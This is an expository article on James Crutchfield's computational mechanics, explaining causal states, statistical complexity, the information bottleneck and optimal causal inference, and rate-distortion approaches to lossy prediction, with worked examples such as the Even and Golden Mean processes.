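# James Crutchfield on Optimal Causal Inference and Lossy Predictive Features

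## Causal states and the memory that prediction needs

James Crutchfield is a physicist at the University of California, Davis. Since the late 1980s he has developed computational mechanics, a theory that measures the structure of a random process by the memory needed to predict it. Three of his co-authored papers examine which parts of the past a model with limited memory should keep, and how much predictive power it loses by forgetting the rest. *Optimal Causal Inference* (Still, Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007; journal version 2010) compresses short stretches of the past while keeping as much information about the future as it can, and proves that with no limit on memory this procedure recovers the ideal predictor of computational mechanics. *Predictive Rate-Distortion for Infinite-Order Markov Processes* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2016) finds that short stretches can badly misrepresent even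 simple processes, and compresses a model of the process instead. Most processes, though, have no ideal predictor of finite size. For these, *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2017) derives upper bounds on how fast the memory has to grow as the permitted loss shrinks to zero.

The theory grew out of the study of turbulence. Crutchfield (2017), in *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*, recalls that physicists of the early 1980s had learned to reconstruct the geometry of a chaotic system from a series of measurements, and then tried to extract its equations of motion in a similar way. This worked only when the researcher happened to choose a mathematical form that suited the system, and a failed attempt did not show which form would work better. Crutchfield wanted to derive states from the statistics of the data rather than from the modeller's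 choice, and he did so by sorting pasts according to what they predict.

The analysis starts with a process, which is a random sequence of symbols that extends endlessly in both directions and has the same probabilities at every time. The present divides the sequence into a past and a future. The analysis relies mainly on three quantities from information theory.

- The entropy of a random quantity X, H[X] = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the uncertainty about its value in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit.
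- The mutual information, I[X; Y] = H[X] − H[X|Y], is the average amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X. It stays the same if X and Y trade places.
- The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)], measures how far a forecast Q departs from the true probabilities P. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.

### Grouping pasts by what they predict

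Two pasts belong to the same causal state when they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

Pr(future | past₁) = Pr(future | past₂).

For a fair coin, every past leads to the same forecast, so there is only one causal state and prediction needs no memory. The repeating sequence 123123… has three causal states, one for each position in the cycle. Each new symbol lengthens the past and takes the process to its next causal state, which may be the same as the last. The causal states and the probabilities of these transitions make up the ε-machine.

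An ε-machine is always unifilar, meaning that the current state and the next symbol together determine the next state. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) prove this in *Computational Mechanics*. Suppose two pasts share a causal state and the symbol s then follows each of them. The probability of s was the same given either past, and so was the probability of s followed by any particular continuation. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the probability of the continuation once s has occurred. This is also the same for both pasts, so the two lengthened pasts share a causal state as well. On a diagram, unifilarity means that no state has two outgoing arrows with the same symbol, as Ellison, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2009) point out in *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present*. Hidden Markov models, whose states produce the symbols but are not observed,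 need not be unifilar, and when they aren't, one cannot calculate the randomness of the process directly from the model.

The entropy of the causal states is the statistical complexity, Cμ. It is the average number of bits needed to record which state the process is in, and Shalizi and Crutchfield show that no equally good predictor uses fewer. By construction, the causal state gives the same forecast as the entire past, so it is what statisticians call a sufficient statistic. If another way of grouping pasts predicts just as well, none of its groups can mix pasts from two causal states, because a blend of two different forecasts is more uncertain than the two forecasts are on average when kept apart. Each group therefore lies inside a single causal state, except for pasts of zero probability, so the group determines the causal state. A quantity that can be computed from another never has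 the larger entropy, so the alternative grouping needs at least Cμ bits. If it needs exactly Cμ, its groups are the causal states under different labels.

This theorem is about predicting the whole future. Someone who wants to predict only the next few symbols can merge causal states whose predictions differ only further ahead, and so use less memory. The theorem also assumes that the exact probabilities of the process are known, but anyone working from data can only estimate them.

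### What "causal" means here

The word refers to a statistical property. Given the causal state, past and future are independent:

Pr(past, future | state) = Pr(past | state) × Pr(future | state).

Still and colleagues call this causal shielding. Shalizi and Crutchfield wrote that causality enters their theory only in the extremely weak sense, taken from David Hume, that events of one kind regularly follow events of another, here with fixed probabilities rather than certainty. Calling the shielding causal does not mean that anyone has manipulated the process to see what follows. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, an essay begun in 2000 and published in 2024, Shalizi and Moore partly defend the name, arguing that this kind of shielding is essential to causation and underlies the statistical methods for inferring it.

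That is fair, but shielding is not enough for causation in the everyday sense. A series of barometer readings has causal states that forecast later readings, but forcing the needle down does not change the weather that will move it next. In *Generative Sequence Modeling for Infinite Memory Processes via Predictive States* (September 2026), Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi avoid the word "causal" for this reason. They use "predictive states" so that readers do not confuse them with causes in the sense of Judea Pearl, whose theory concerns what would happen under an intervention. Shalizi also co-wrote the proofs for "causal states". The idea has had many other names, and Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi list independent versions of it, from Wesley Salmon's philosophy of explanation in 1971 to machine learning papers of the 2000s.

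### What the memory buys

Cμ is what perfect prediction costs. What it gains is the excess entropy, E = I[past; future], the number of bits by which knowledge of the past reduces uncertainty about the future. Because the causal state carries everything in the past that bears on the future, it can stand in for the past:

E = I[state; future] = Cμ − H[state | future].

The gap between Cμ and E is the uncertainty about the present state that would remain after seeing the entire future. This uncertainty is an entropy, which is never negative, so E cannot exceed Cμ. Shalizi and Crutchfield warn against treating E as the amount of information a process stores, because it is only a lower bound. The bound can be very loose. *Time's Barbed Arrow* (Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney, 2009) compares the observed sequence to an encrypted message, because E can be close to zero even when a process has a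 great deal of internal structure. An analyst who looks only at mutual information will then mistake that structure for noise.

Two binary processes, used as examples in both the first paper and the 2016 paper, show how much the memory needed for prediction can differ from the information it provides about the future. In the Even Process, 1s come in blocks of even length between 0s. In the Golden Mean Process, no two 0s occur in a row. Each process has two causal states, A and B, and the two machines are almost identical.

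| | Even Process | Golden Mean Process |
|---|---|---|
| From A, with probability ½ each | 0 and stay in A, or 1 and go to B | 1 and stay in A, or 0 and go to B |
| From B, with certainty | 1 and go to A | 1 and go to A |
| Probabilities of A and B | 2/3 and 1/3 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| Cμ | 0.918 bits | 0.918 bits |
| New randomness per symbol | 0.667 bits | 0.667 bits |
| H[state given future] | 0 | 0.667 bits |
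| E | 0.918 bits | 0.252 bits |

The two processes differ only in which symbol goes with each of A's two arrows. Every visit to B follows a visit to A, and half the visits to A lead to B, so A is twice as common as B in both processes. That gives Cμ = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits. Only state A involves a coin toss, so each process produces two thirds of a bit of new randomness per symbol.

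In the Even Process, A means that an even number of 1s (possibly none) has occurred since the last 0, and B means an odd number. No fixed window of recent symbols is enough to track this, because a run of 1s can be longer than the window. An observer who starts watching in the middle of such a run cannot tell whether the process is in A or B. With each further 1, the odds of A against B alternate between 2:1 and even, until a 0 shows that the process is in A. These two conditions of partial knowledge are transient causal states, which occur only while an observer is working out which state the process is in. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes such states as the effort of synchronisation. Cμ is calculated from only the recurrent states, to which the process keeps returning.

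In the Even Process, the future determines the present state. An even number of 1s before the next 0 means the process is in state A, and an odd number means it is in state B. Since the future leaves no uncertainty about the state, all the information the process stores is about its future, and E equals Cμ.

In the Golden Mean Process, the state records whether the last symbol was a 0. If the next symbol is a 0, the state must have been A. If it is a 1, A and B are equally likely, and later symbols can't distinguish them because the process is in A after the 1 either way. This leaves one bit of uncertainty about the state two thirds of the time, or 0.667 bits on average. Subtracting that from the Cμ of 0.918 bits gives an E of 0.252 bits. The result agrees with Shalizi and Moore's general formula for processes in which only the last symbol matters, where E equals Cμ minus the randomness per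 symbol.

Knowing the current state helps equally in predicting the next symbol of either process. In both, a third of all symbols are 0s, so someone with no memory faces 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the next symbol. Knowing the state reduces this by 0.252 bits, to 0.667. That is the whole gain in the Golden Mean Process, but in the Even Process the same memory also removes another 0.667 bits of uncertainty about the symbols after that.

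### Predicting with less than the full memory

Rate-distortion theory is the general theory of how to save memory by giving up accuracy. Claude Shannon introduced it for sources that produce more information than a channel can carry. It requires a source to compress and a distortion measure, which is a rule that assigns a number to how bad a given encoding is. The goal is to find the encoding that keeps the least information about the source while its average distortion stays below a chosen limit. The search covers all possible encodings, including ones that assign codewords partly at random. No distortion measure is universal, so the user has to supply one for each application and, in doing so, decide which details matter.

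The information bottleneck supplies the rule indirectly. The user names a second variable, Y, that the compressed version of X should remain informative about. The method then looks for the summary R that maximises

I[R; Y] − (1/β) I[X; R].

The trade-off parameter β sets the weight on keeping information about Y relative to compressing X. A small β gives every x the same summary, while a large β preserves almost all the information X has about Y. Still and colleagues, who write λ for 1/β, concede that this linear trade-off is an ad hoc assumption and justify it by its results. The choice of Y now determines the distortion measure, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the probabilities of Y given the original x and the probabilities of Y given its summary. The average distortion equals I[X; Y] − I[R; Y], the information about Y lost in compression.

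For a time series the choice of Y is natural. X is the past, Y is the future, and R is a predictive feature, any summary of the past that a model keeps for the sake of prediction. Its code rate is I[past; R], and its predictive distortion is

d = E − I[R; future].

In the Golden Mean Process, for example, a model with no memory always forecasts a 1 with probability 2/3. A third of the time, the last symbol was a 0, so the next must be a 1, and the divergence between the true distribution and the forecast is log₂(3/2), or 0.585 bits. The rest of the time, 0 and 1 are equally likely and the divergence is 0.085 bits. The weighted average is 0.252 bits, which equals E, as expected for a model that keeps no information about the past.

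Plotting the lowest achievable distortion against the code rate gives a trade-off curve. Models above the curve use more memory than their accuracy requires, and no model can fall below it. The curve shows both the best accuracy for a fixed memory and the smallest memory for a fixed accuracy. It starts at a distortion of E, where the code rate is zero, and reaches zero distortion at a code rate of Cμ, where the feature has become the causal states. One bit of memory can never remove more than one bit of distortion, because a summary of the past cannot hold more information about the future than it holds about the past. The Even Process reaches this limit from one end of the curve to the other, with 0.918 bits of memory removing 0.918 bits of distortion. In the Golden Mean Process, the same memory removes only 0.252 bits, so on average it takes about 3.65 bits of memory to predict one bit.

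## Optimal causal inference: compressing the past to predict the future

In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) had in mind problems such as speech, where a transcript keeps the words and drops nearly everything else in the sound. A year later, in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) identified the method's extreme case with the causal states of computational mechanics. Their note deals with a single input X and output Y instead of a time series, and puts two inputs in the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for Y. This grouping keeps everything X reveals about Y using the least memory, so the bottleneck should produce it as β grows without bound. The note doesn't prove this, and Shalizi and Crutchfield were unsure whether the bottleneck's iterative algorithm would still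 be valid in that limit.

Still and Crutchfield (2007), in *Structure or Noise?*, came to the bottleneck from the other direction. They took causal shielding as the goal of any predictive model, and measured how far a model falls short of it by I[past; future | R], the information that past and future still share given the model's state. Because R depends on the future only through the past, this quantity equals E − I[R; future], the predictive distortion. Still and Crutchfield then looked for the feature that minimises the code rate plus β times the distortion. Since E belongs to the process and no choice of model can change it, this is the same as maximising

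I[R; future] − (1/β) I[past; R],

which is the bottleneck's objective for a time series. *Optimal Causal Inference* uses this objective too, and supplies the detailed proof and most of the examples. When the probabilities of the process are known, Still and colleagues call the method optimal causal filtering (OCF).

### Finding the best features

The objective penalizes the code rate, not the feature's entropy. The two differ when the assignment of pasts to states involves randomness. If a model assigns each past to one of eight states by rolling a fair die, the feature has three bits of entropy, but the code rate is zero because the state carries no information about the past. When each past determines its state, the two quantities are equal.

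Tishby and colleagues showed that the best assignment has an exponential form. With divergences measured in bits, it is

Pr(r | past) = [Pr(r) / Z] × 2^(−β D(past, r)).

Here D(past, r) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true probabilities of the future, given this past, to the forecast attached to the feature value r. Z makes the probabilities for each past add up to one. A past is therefore most likely to be assigned to a value that is common and whose forecast is close to the true probabilities, and β sets how much a poor forecast lowers the probability of a value.

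In the Golden Mean Process, a 1 always follows a 0. Suppose two values of R currently have the forecasts of the causal states A and B. A past that ends in 0 matches B's forecast exactly. It diverges from A's forecast by one bit, because the next symbol is certain to be 1 and A's forecast gives that a probability of only 1/2. A is twice as common as B, so at β = 1 the weights are 2/3 × 1/2 for A and 1/3 × 1 for B. These are equal, so the past goes to each value half the time. At β = 10 it goes to A's value only 0.2% of the time.

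That calculation is only one step, because the forecasts also depend on the assignment. If some pasts that end in 0 go to A, the forecast attached to A has to change. The algorithm therefore alternates between updating the forecasts and updating the assignment. From a starting assignment, it computes how common each value is and averages the forecasts of the pasts assigned to that value. It then reassigns every past using the formula above, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

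Tishby and colleagues proved that the iteration converges, but noted that the solution need not be unique. The iteration can stop at an assignment that no small change would improve, even though a very different one would score higher. In the worst case, all values of R start with the same forecast. Every past is then equally far from all of them, and the algorithm cannot separate the values at any β.

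Still and Crutchfield reduce this risk with deterministic annealing. They begin with a small β, where one state is enough, let the algorithm settle, then multiply β by 1.1 and let it settle again. As β grows, memory is penalized less and states split. In *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (2014), Marzen and Crutchfield instead tried 500 random starting points for each β and kept the best result, raising the number to 5,000 when the curve had an impossible shape. Even then, they could not rule out suboptimal solutions at low code rates.

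### Why the causal states appear in the limit

The main theorem of the 2010 paper says that OCF recovers the causal states as β goes to infinity. The proof has two steps.

The first shows that randomness disappears from the assignment. For a given past, compare a value r with a better-fitting value r′. The ratio of their probabilities is

[Pr(r) / Pr(r′)] × 2^(−β [D(past, r) − D(past, r′)]).

The difference in the brackets is positive, so the ratio shrinks to zero as β grows, even if r′ has only a slight advantage. In the limit, each past maps only to the value whose forecast fits it best.

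The second step identifies the groups. Two pasts that give the same probabilities for the future have the same divergence from every forecast, so they are assigned to the same group. The divergence is zero only when the forecast matches a past's probabilities exactly. If every past has an exactly matching forecast, pasts that give different probabilities must therefore be in different groups, and the groups are the causal states.

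An exact match is possible only if R has at least as many values as there are causal states and the algorithm has not stopped at a poor solution, such as the one with identical forecasts. The theorem therefore applies to the best solution at each β. For a process with finite Cμ, the causal states score E − Cμ/β on the objective. The best feature must score at least as high, so it loses at most Cμ/β bits of predictable information, which is less than 0.01 bits for the Golden Mean Process at β = 100. Its code rate also cannot exceed Cμ, because it would then score lower than the causal states. The optimum is the right solution, but the iteration may not reach it, so the doubt that Shalizi and Crutchfield raised about the algorithm partly remains.

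Setting the weight on memory, 1/β, to zero from the start would leave only I[R; future] to maximise, and every fully predictive grouping of pasts would score equally well. The Golden Mean Process, for example, has five possible pasts of length three. A model could keep all five apart, using 2.25 bits of memory, or sort them into the two causal states, using 0.918 bits. Both capture the same 0.252 bits about the future, but any positive weight on memory, however small, favours the smaller model. The limit therefore reproduces the order of priorities in the 2000 note, which is to maximise prediction first and then minimise memory. Reversing that order gives a model with a single state and no memory.

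Such ties also occur outside time series. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) considers interventions, and groups two values of X if setting X to either one has the same effect on Y. When the objective gives no weight to compression, this grouping is still an optimum, but the paper guarantees that it is the only one when the summary has exactly as many values as there are groups.

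### The objection to a linear trade-off

The objective trades 1/β bits of prediction for each bit of memory saved, whether the model is large or small. Shalizi and Crutchfield called both this linear exchange and the choice of β ad hoc. They thought this might be acceptable for practical data compression, but they preferred causal states, which keep all the predictive information, for describing the structure of a natural process.

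In later papers, Crutchfield answers his own objection with the limit theorem. He and Still argue that an otherwise ad hoc method gains a "structural grounding" because it captures the process's causal architecture.

The theorem is weaker support than they suggest, because it concerns only the end of the curve where the penalty on memory approaches zero. The comparison with the causal states would still hold if the objective used the square of the code rate, because the loss would go to zero with the penalty and the code rate could not exceed Cμ. So recovering the causal states does not single out the linear penalty, nor does it show whether a model with half the memory is sensible.

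A better defence starts from the constrained problem behind the objective, which is to find the smallest distortion at each code rate. Adding a weighted penalty is a standard way to solve such problems. On this view, β sets the position on the trade-off curve and doesn't express a preference about how to value memory. At each setting, 1/β is the rate at which prediction improves as memory is added. Where the curve bends steadily, each point has its own slope and can be reached with some β.

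This works less well when part of the curve is straight. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, analysed the case in which X completely determines Y, as when every image has one correct label. Each extra bit of memory then adds exactly one bit of prediction until nothing is left to predict. At β = 1 all the points on the sloping part are equally good, and for any larger β the optimum jumps to the fully predictive end. Varying β therefore skips every intermediate model. Kolchinsky and colleagues propose a different objective that can recover the whole curve. The same problem affects some time series, including the Even Process when the pasts and futures are unlimited in length. A linear trade-off is therefore a sound way to explore many processes but not all, and neither the theorem nor the slope argument determines which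 point on the curve to choose.

### Compressing three known processes

Still and colleagues tested OCF on processes whose probabilities they could calculate exactly, using pasts of three symbols and futures of two. For the Golden Mean Process, OCF found the correct two states. These states have a code rate of 41% of the entropy of the three-symbol past, so a model can discard the other 59% without losing any predictive power.

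The random-random XOR process, by contrast, allows no lossless compression. It repeats a pattern of three bits, two of them random and the third their exclusive or (XOR), which is 0 if the two agree and 1 if they differ. All eight pasts of length three can occur, and each gives different probabilities for the next two symbols, so OCF found eight states. The full model needs 2.92 bits. Approximate models also have to be large to keep most of the predictive information. A four-state model keeps 50% of it with about 0.96 bits, or 33% of the full size, and keeping 90% takes about 2.04 bits, or 70%.

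Much of that difficulty comes from not knowing where the triplets begin. After the past 001, for instance, the observer can tell that these symbols are not a complete triplet, because the XOR of 0 and 0 is 0, but the next symbol could still be either a random bit or an XOR. An observer who has watched long enough to know the position needs only five states: one for the start of a triplet, two to remember the first random bit, and two to remember the coming XOR. These five are the recurrent causal states of the process itself, while the eight states describe the best use of a three-symbol window.

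*Structure or Noise?* contains a more encouraging example, the simple nondeterministic source. It produces a 0 with probability ½(1 − 1/(n + 1)), where n is the number of 1s since the last 0. This probability starts at 0 and rises through 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8 towards one half. Every value of n is a separate causal state, so there are infinitely many. A past of five symbols can distinguish only six cases, n = 0 to 4 and five 1s in a row. Still and Crutchfield compressed these pasts to predict the next two symbols.

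| States in the model | Code rate | Predictable information kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0% |
| 2 | 0.81 bits | 91% |
| 3 | 1.43 bits | 98% |
| 4 | 1.92 bits | 99.5% |
| 6 | 2.46 bits | 100% |

The first few states matter most because later states give similar forecasts. A 0 is impossible after another 0 and has a probability of one quarter after a single 1, but after two or more 1s the probability is between one third and one half. The three-state model gives the two most distinctive cases their own states and groups the rest together. Still and Crutchfield judged this model a good compromise because it lies near a bend in the curve. They call a process causally compressible when a much smaller model can predict nearly as well as the full one. By that standard, this source is easier to approximate than the XOR process, even though it has infinitely many causal states and the XOR process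 has five.

### Estimating the number of states from data

All these results assume exact probabilities. Someone with a short recording has to estimate them, and chance makes pasts look different even when they predict the same future. Each additional state can capture some of these accidental differences, so the measured predictive information keeps rising with the number of states, and an uncorrected method would produce causal states that don't exist.

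*Optimal Causal Inference* adds a correction, and calls the resulting method optimal causal estimation. The correction comes from Still and Bialek, in *How many clusters?*, who treated the sampling error as a small disturbance of the true probabilities and calculated how much it inflates the information on average. To leading order, when each past belongs to just one state, the amount to subtract is

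(k^L − 1) Nc / (2M ln 2) bits,

where k is the number of different symbols, L the length of the future, Nc the number of states and M the number of observations. The penalty rises with the number of possible futures, since there are more probabilities to estimate, and falls as data accumulate. The method calculates the measured information for each number of states, subtracts the penalty and picks the number with the highest result.

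Still and colleagues tried this on 100 symbols from each of two processes. A window of three past and two future symbols can take 96 positions in each sequence, so M = 96. With k = 2 and L = 2, the penalty is 3/(2 × 96 × ln 2), or about 0.023 bits per state. An extra state is worth adding only if it increases the measured information by more than that.

For the Golden Mean Process, the method gave two states, which is correct by a wide margin. With the true probabilities, the second state adds 0.252 bits and a third would add nothing.

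For the Even Process, in which 1s come in blocks of even length, the method chose three states. The 2010 paper calls this correct, and Still's lecture slides, *Optimal predictive inference*, also give three as the optimal number. Two of these are recurrent causal states. The third is transient because it corresponds to the past 111, which is consistent with either recurrent state.

Three states are still the right number for predicting from three-symbol windows, because the past 111 occurs a third of the time and its forecast is halfway between those of the other two states. Calculated from the true probabilities, giving 111 its own state adds 0.063 bits, nearly three times the penalty. But three is not the number of states the process keeps returning to. As the windows get longer, the ambiguous past, which consists entirely of 1s, becomes rarer, and its contribution to the entropy of the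 states shrinks toward zero.

Two successes on processes whose answers were known in advance are weak evidence for the method. They don't show how often the method would give the correct answer across repeated samples, or how its accuracy depends on the amount of data. The correction also treats observations as independent counts, even though neighbouring windows share four of their five symbols.

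Still and Bialek had tested the correction more widely, but on clustering problems rather than time series. With data from five bell curves, it found all five clusters at six of seven sample sizes and four clusters at the smallest size. In a second set of tests, they varied the amount of data and the overlap between the curves. Whenever the method failed, it found too few clusters. They stress that it finds the largest number of clusters the data can resolve, which matches the true number only if a true number exists and the sample is large enough.

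The same caution applies to causal states. For the simple nondeterministic source, going from two states to three raises the share of predictable information captured from 91% to 98%, but the gain is only about 0.01 bits, less than half the penalty for a 100-symbol sample. At that sample size, optimal causal estimation should usually stop at two states. It would need roughly 200 observations to justify a third.

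## Lossy causal states: compressing a model instead of raw sequences

OCF needs a table giving the probability of every possible past block followed by every possible future block. In their 2016 paper, Marzen and Crutchfield object that this table becomes unmanageable before the blocks are long enough. With k different symbols, pasts of length M and futures of length N, it has k^(M+N) entries. They put the practical limit at about 100,000 rows and columns, which allows at most 16 binary symbols for the past and 16 for the future. Most researchers had used five or fewer.

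Short blocks can miss most of the information that the Even Process's past and future share. The total is 0.918 bits, but the blocks in the 2010 paper, with three past symbols and two future ones, share only 0.292 bits, or 32%, although Marzen and Crutchfield give the figure as 27%. The rest is lost to blocks made up entirely of 1s, which leave the state ambiguous. The probability of such a block halves only with every two symbols added. With eight symbols on each side, each block is ambiguous one time in 16, so the two blocks share (15/16)², or 88%, of the total. Marzen and Crutchfield put the length needed for 90% at about eight symbols each way. The Even Process allows 4,180 of the 65,536 binary sequences of length 16. If state A produced a 1 nine times in ten instead of half the time, capturing 90% would take nearly 60 symbols on each side, and the table of sequences would be too large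 for any computer to store.

Short blocks work well for some processes. In the Golden Mean Process only the last symbol matters, so one past symbol and one future symbol capture all of E. In general, the shortfall is at most σ(M) + σ(N), where σ(L) is the information that the past and future still share once the L symbols between them are known. This is small for the simple nondeterministic source. One-symbol blocks give nearly the right trade-off curve there at low code rates, but they miss the infinite series of further states needed for more accurate prediction.

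### Replacing pasts and futures with states

Marzen and Crutchfield avoid the table by starting from a model of the process. Their method uses the causal states defined earlier, now called forward-time causal states (S⁺), and reverse-time causal states (S⁻), which group futures. Two futures belong to the same reverse-time state when they give the same probabilities for every possible past. In the Even Process, the reverse-time state records whether an even or odd number of 1s will come before the next 0. Reverse-time states contain everything about the future that the past can help predict, so the information they share with the forward-time states, I[S⁺; S⁻], equals E.

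The first result is that compressing the past is equivalent to compressing its causal states. Take any predictive feature R, and suppose it treats two pasts in the same causal state differently. Replace its assignment with the average over all pasts in that state. Each value of R still occurs equally often with each causal state, so its forecast and the distortion stay the same. The code rate splits into two parts:

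I[past; R] = I[S⁺; R] + I[past; R | S⁺].

The second part is information about which of the pasts in a causal state occurred. It is useless for prediction, and the averaged assignment reduces it to zero. The best features therefore depend on the past only through its causal state, which is why Marzen and Crutchfield call them lossy causal states. The argument works for any distortion measure that compares the true probabilities of the future with those predicted from the feature.

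Replacing the future takes a stronger condition. An f-divergence is a measure of the form

Σ Pr(future | past) × f(Pr(future | past) / Pr(future | r)),

where the sum runs over all futures and r is the value of the feature. Taking f to be the logarithm gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Once the reverse-time state is known, the past says nothing more about which of its futures will occur, so

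Pr(future | past) = Pr(future | s⁻) × Pr(s⁻ | past).

The same holds with r in place of the past, because r depends on the future only through the past. The factor Pr(future | s⁻) is in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so it cancels. All futures in a reverse-time state then have the same ratio, and their probabilities within the state add up to one, so the divergence has the same value when calculated over reverse-time states instead of futures.

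With squared error, the factor does not cancel. The difference between the two probabilities is multiplied by Pr(future | s⁻) and then squared, so each reverse-time state is weighted by the sum of Pr(future | s⁻)² over its futures. A state with two equally likely futures has weight 1/2, and one with eight has weight 1/8. Squared error therefore emphasizes predicting some reverse-time states more than others, for reasons unrelated to the past. Marzen and Crutchfield derive these weights in their 2014 preprint, but the theorem there assumes that the distortion is the same for futures and reverse-time states. The published theorem identifies a family of measures for which the two distortions are equal.

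The proofs treat infinitely long sequences as if one could list them and add up their probabilities. Marzen and Crutchfield acknowledge this and suggest proving the results for finite blocks first, then letting the block length grow. They expect this to work for stationary ergodic processes, in which a single long sequence reveals all the statistics, but not for nonergodic ones.

Together, the two substitutions turn the bottleneck objective into

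I[R; S⁻] − (1/β) I[S⁺; R].

The algorithm is the same alternating procedure as before, applied to a table of forward-time against reverse-time states, which has four entries for the Even Process. Marzen and Crutchfield call the method the causal information bottleneck, but unlike the 2024 method of the same name, it does not involve interventions. Because the full set of causal states is known in advance, the search can also start from the perfect predictor and lower β, instead of starting from one state and raising β until it splits.

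### When the trade-off curve is a straight line

In the Even Process, each forward-time state occurs with only one reverse-time state, because runs of 1s have even length. Knowing one state is the same as knowing the other, so I[R; S⁻] = I[R; S⁺], and the objective becomes

(1 − 1/β) I[R; S⁺].

For β below 1, the factor in brackets is negative, so the best feature keeps no memory and the process is modeled as a biased coin. For β above 1, the factor is positive and the best feature keeps both causal states. At β = 1, every feature that depends only on the causal state scores zero. The code rate therefore jumps from 0 to 0.918 bits at β = 1, which physicists call a first-order phase transition. The trade-off curve is a straight line.

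When they applied OCF to blocks of two to five symbols, Marzen and Crutchfield instead obtained curved lines that overestimated the code rate, along with several transitions at larger values of β. The curvature and the extra transitions are artefacts of the block length. For example, the ambiguous past 111 looks like a third state that a larger model could distinguish.

This undercuts Still and colleagues' 2010 interpretation of abrupt bends in the curve as distinct scales of structure in the process, each with its own natural model. If that were right, their curve for the Even Process would imply intermediate scales, which the process doesn't have. Bends can still be meaningful when the blocks capture nearly all of E, as they do for the simple nondeterministic source. Before interpreting a bend, one has to check that it persists as the blocks get longer.

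The same algebra applies to another example from the 2010 paper, the repeating sequence 00110011…. It has four causal states, one for each position in the cycle, and two bits of predictable information. Blocks of three past and two future symbols capture both bits, so the blocks are long enough here. Still and colleagues report that, as the penalty on memory falls, OCF moves from one state to a two-state model and then to four states. The two-state model keeps one bit and predicts one bit, so it scores 1 − 1/β. The four-state model scores twice that, and the one-state model scores zero. The two-state model is therefore never the single best choice, because it scores below the one-state model when β is below 1, scores below the four-state model when β is above 1, and ties with both at β = 1.

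The two-state model in the 2010 paper groups the positions followed by 00 or 11 separately from those followed by 01 or 10. There are three ways to divide four positions into two pairs, and each keeps one bit and predicts one bit, so the objective gives no reason to prefer this one. Still and colleagues nevertheless took the grouping as evidence that the approximation had captured a basic regularity of the sequence.

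Kolchinsky and colleagues found that the same problem occurs whenever X completely determines Y, as it does for the Even Process once causal states replace the sequences. They fix this by penalising the square of the code rate. For the Even Process, the optimal code then keeps β/2 bits, up to the full 0.918 bits, so varying β reaches every point on the line.

The features at a given point on the line may not be informative. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that each point can be reached by random forgetting, which stores the full answer with some fixed probability and a blank otherwise. In the four-symbol cycle, a model that stores the exact position half the time and a blank otherwise also keeps one bit and predicts one bit. They got similarly arbitrary results when they trained a neural network to compress images of handwritten digits. The linear penalty produced an uncompressed representation,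 ten clusters or a single cluster. The squared penalty produced intermediate numbers of clusters, but the groupings changed from run to run. One three-cluster solution gave the digits 1 and 7 their own clusters and put the other eight together.

Straight segments also occur in processes with only some of the Even Process's regularity. Suppose the forward-time and reverse-time states can be sorted into matching groups, so that a state in one group never occurs with a state from a different group. The group is then known from either side of the present, and remembering it takes exactly as much information about the past as it provides about the future. Marzen and Crutchfield conclude that the optimum should acquire one feature for each group at β = 1. They suspected that nearly separate groups would produce almost equally sharp transitions, but in an earlier study of four slightly overlapping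 clusters, the clusters emerged gradually through three separate transitions.

### Which states are worth remembering first

For most processes the curve bends, and different causal states appear at different points as the penalty on memory falls. Marzen and Crutchfield used this to rank the causal states of the Tent Map, a simple chaotic system. The map turns a number x between 0 and 1 into ax if x is below one half, and into a(1 − x) otherwise. They set a to about 1.77 and recorded 0 when x was in the lower half of the interval and 1 when it was in the upper half. The resulting process has four causal states.

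| State | Share of the time | Next symbol and state | Uncertainty about next symbol | Divergence from memoryless forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 1, to B | 0 bits | 1.24 bits |
| B | 11% | 0, to C (68%); 1, to A (32%) | 0.90 bits | 0.83 bits |
| C | 29% | 1, to D (73%); 0, to A (27%) | 0.83 bits | 0.24 bits |
| D | 49% | 1, to D (57%); 0, to C (43%) | 0.99 bits | 0.03 bits |

As β rises, state A gets its own feature first, then B. C and D share a feature until prediction has to be almost perfect. Ranking the states by how predictable the next symbol is would put C ahead of B.

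The last column explains the difference. It measures how far each state's forecast for the entire future is from the forecast of a model with no memory. In state C the next symbol is a 1 with probability 73%, which is close to the 64% frequency of 1s overall, so a model that doesn't record state C still predicts fairly well. In state B a 1 is unlikely, so the memoryless forecast is badly wrong. Recording a state is useful when it changes the forecast, even if the new forecast is uncertain.

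The ranking also depends on the direction of time. The Random Insertion Process has three forward-time and four reverse-time causal states. The state probabilities give an entropy of about 1.52 bits for the forward-time states, which predict the future, and 1.85 bits for the reverse-time states, which reconstruct the past. The text of the 2016 paper swaps these values, giving 1.8 and 1.5 bits. The two trade-off curves look alike until the distortion falls below about 0.1 bits. One forward-time state always occurs with the same reverse-time state, so it appears in both curves at β = 1. The remaining states appear in different patterns, and the last two reverse-time states appear only at β = 5.

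### From features to working models

Marzen and Crutchfield give two reasons to use an approximate model even when one already has a perfect model. Experimenters can generate a stimulus from a known model and test whether an animal's sensory system predicts it as well as its limited memory allows. A perfect model may also be too large to understand, and compressing it can show which distinctions matter.

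When the source of the data is unknown, the accuracy of the inferred model limits the accuracy of the method. Marzen and Crutchfield had to approximate even the simple nondeterministic source, because it has infinitely many causal states. They used blocks of ten symbols, and the resulting curve was wrong only at very low distortion. They had no general bound on how much an error in the model changes the curve.

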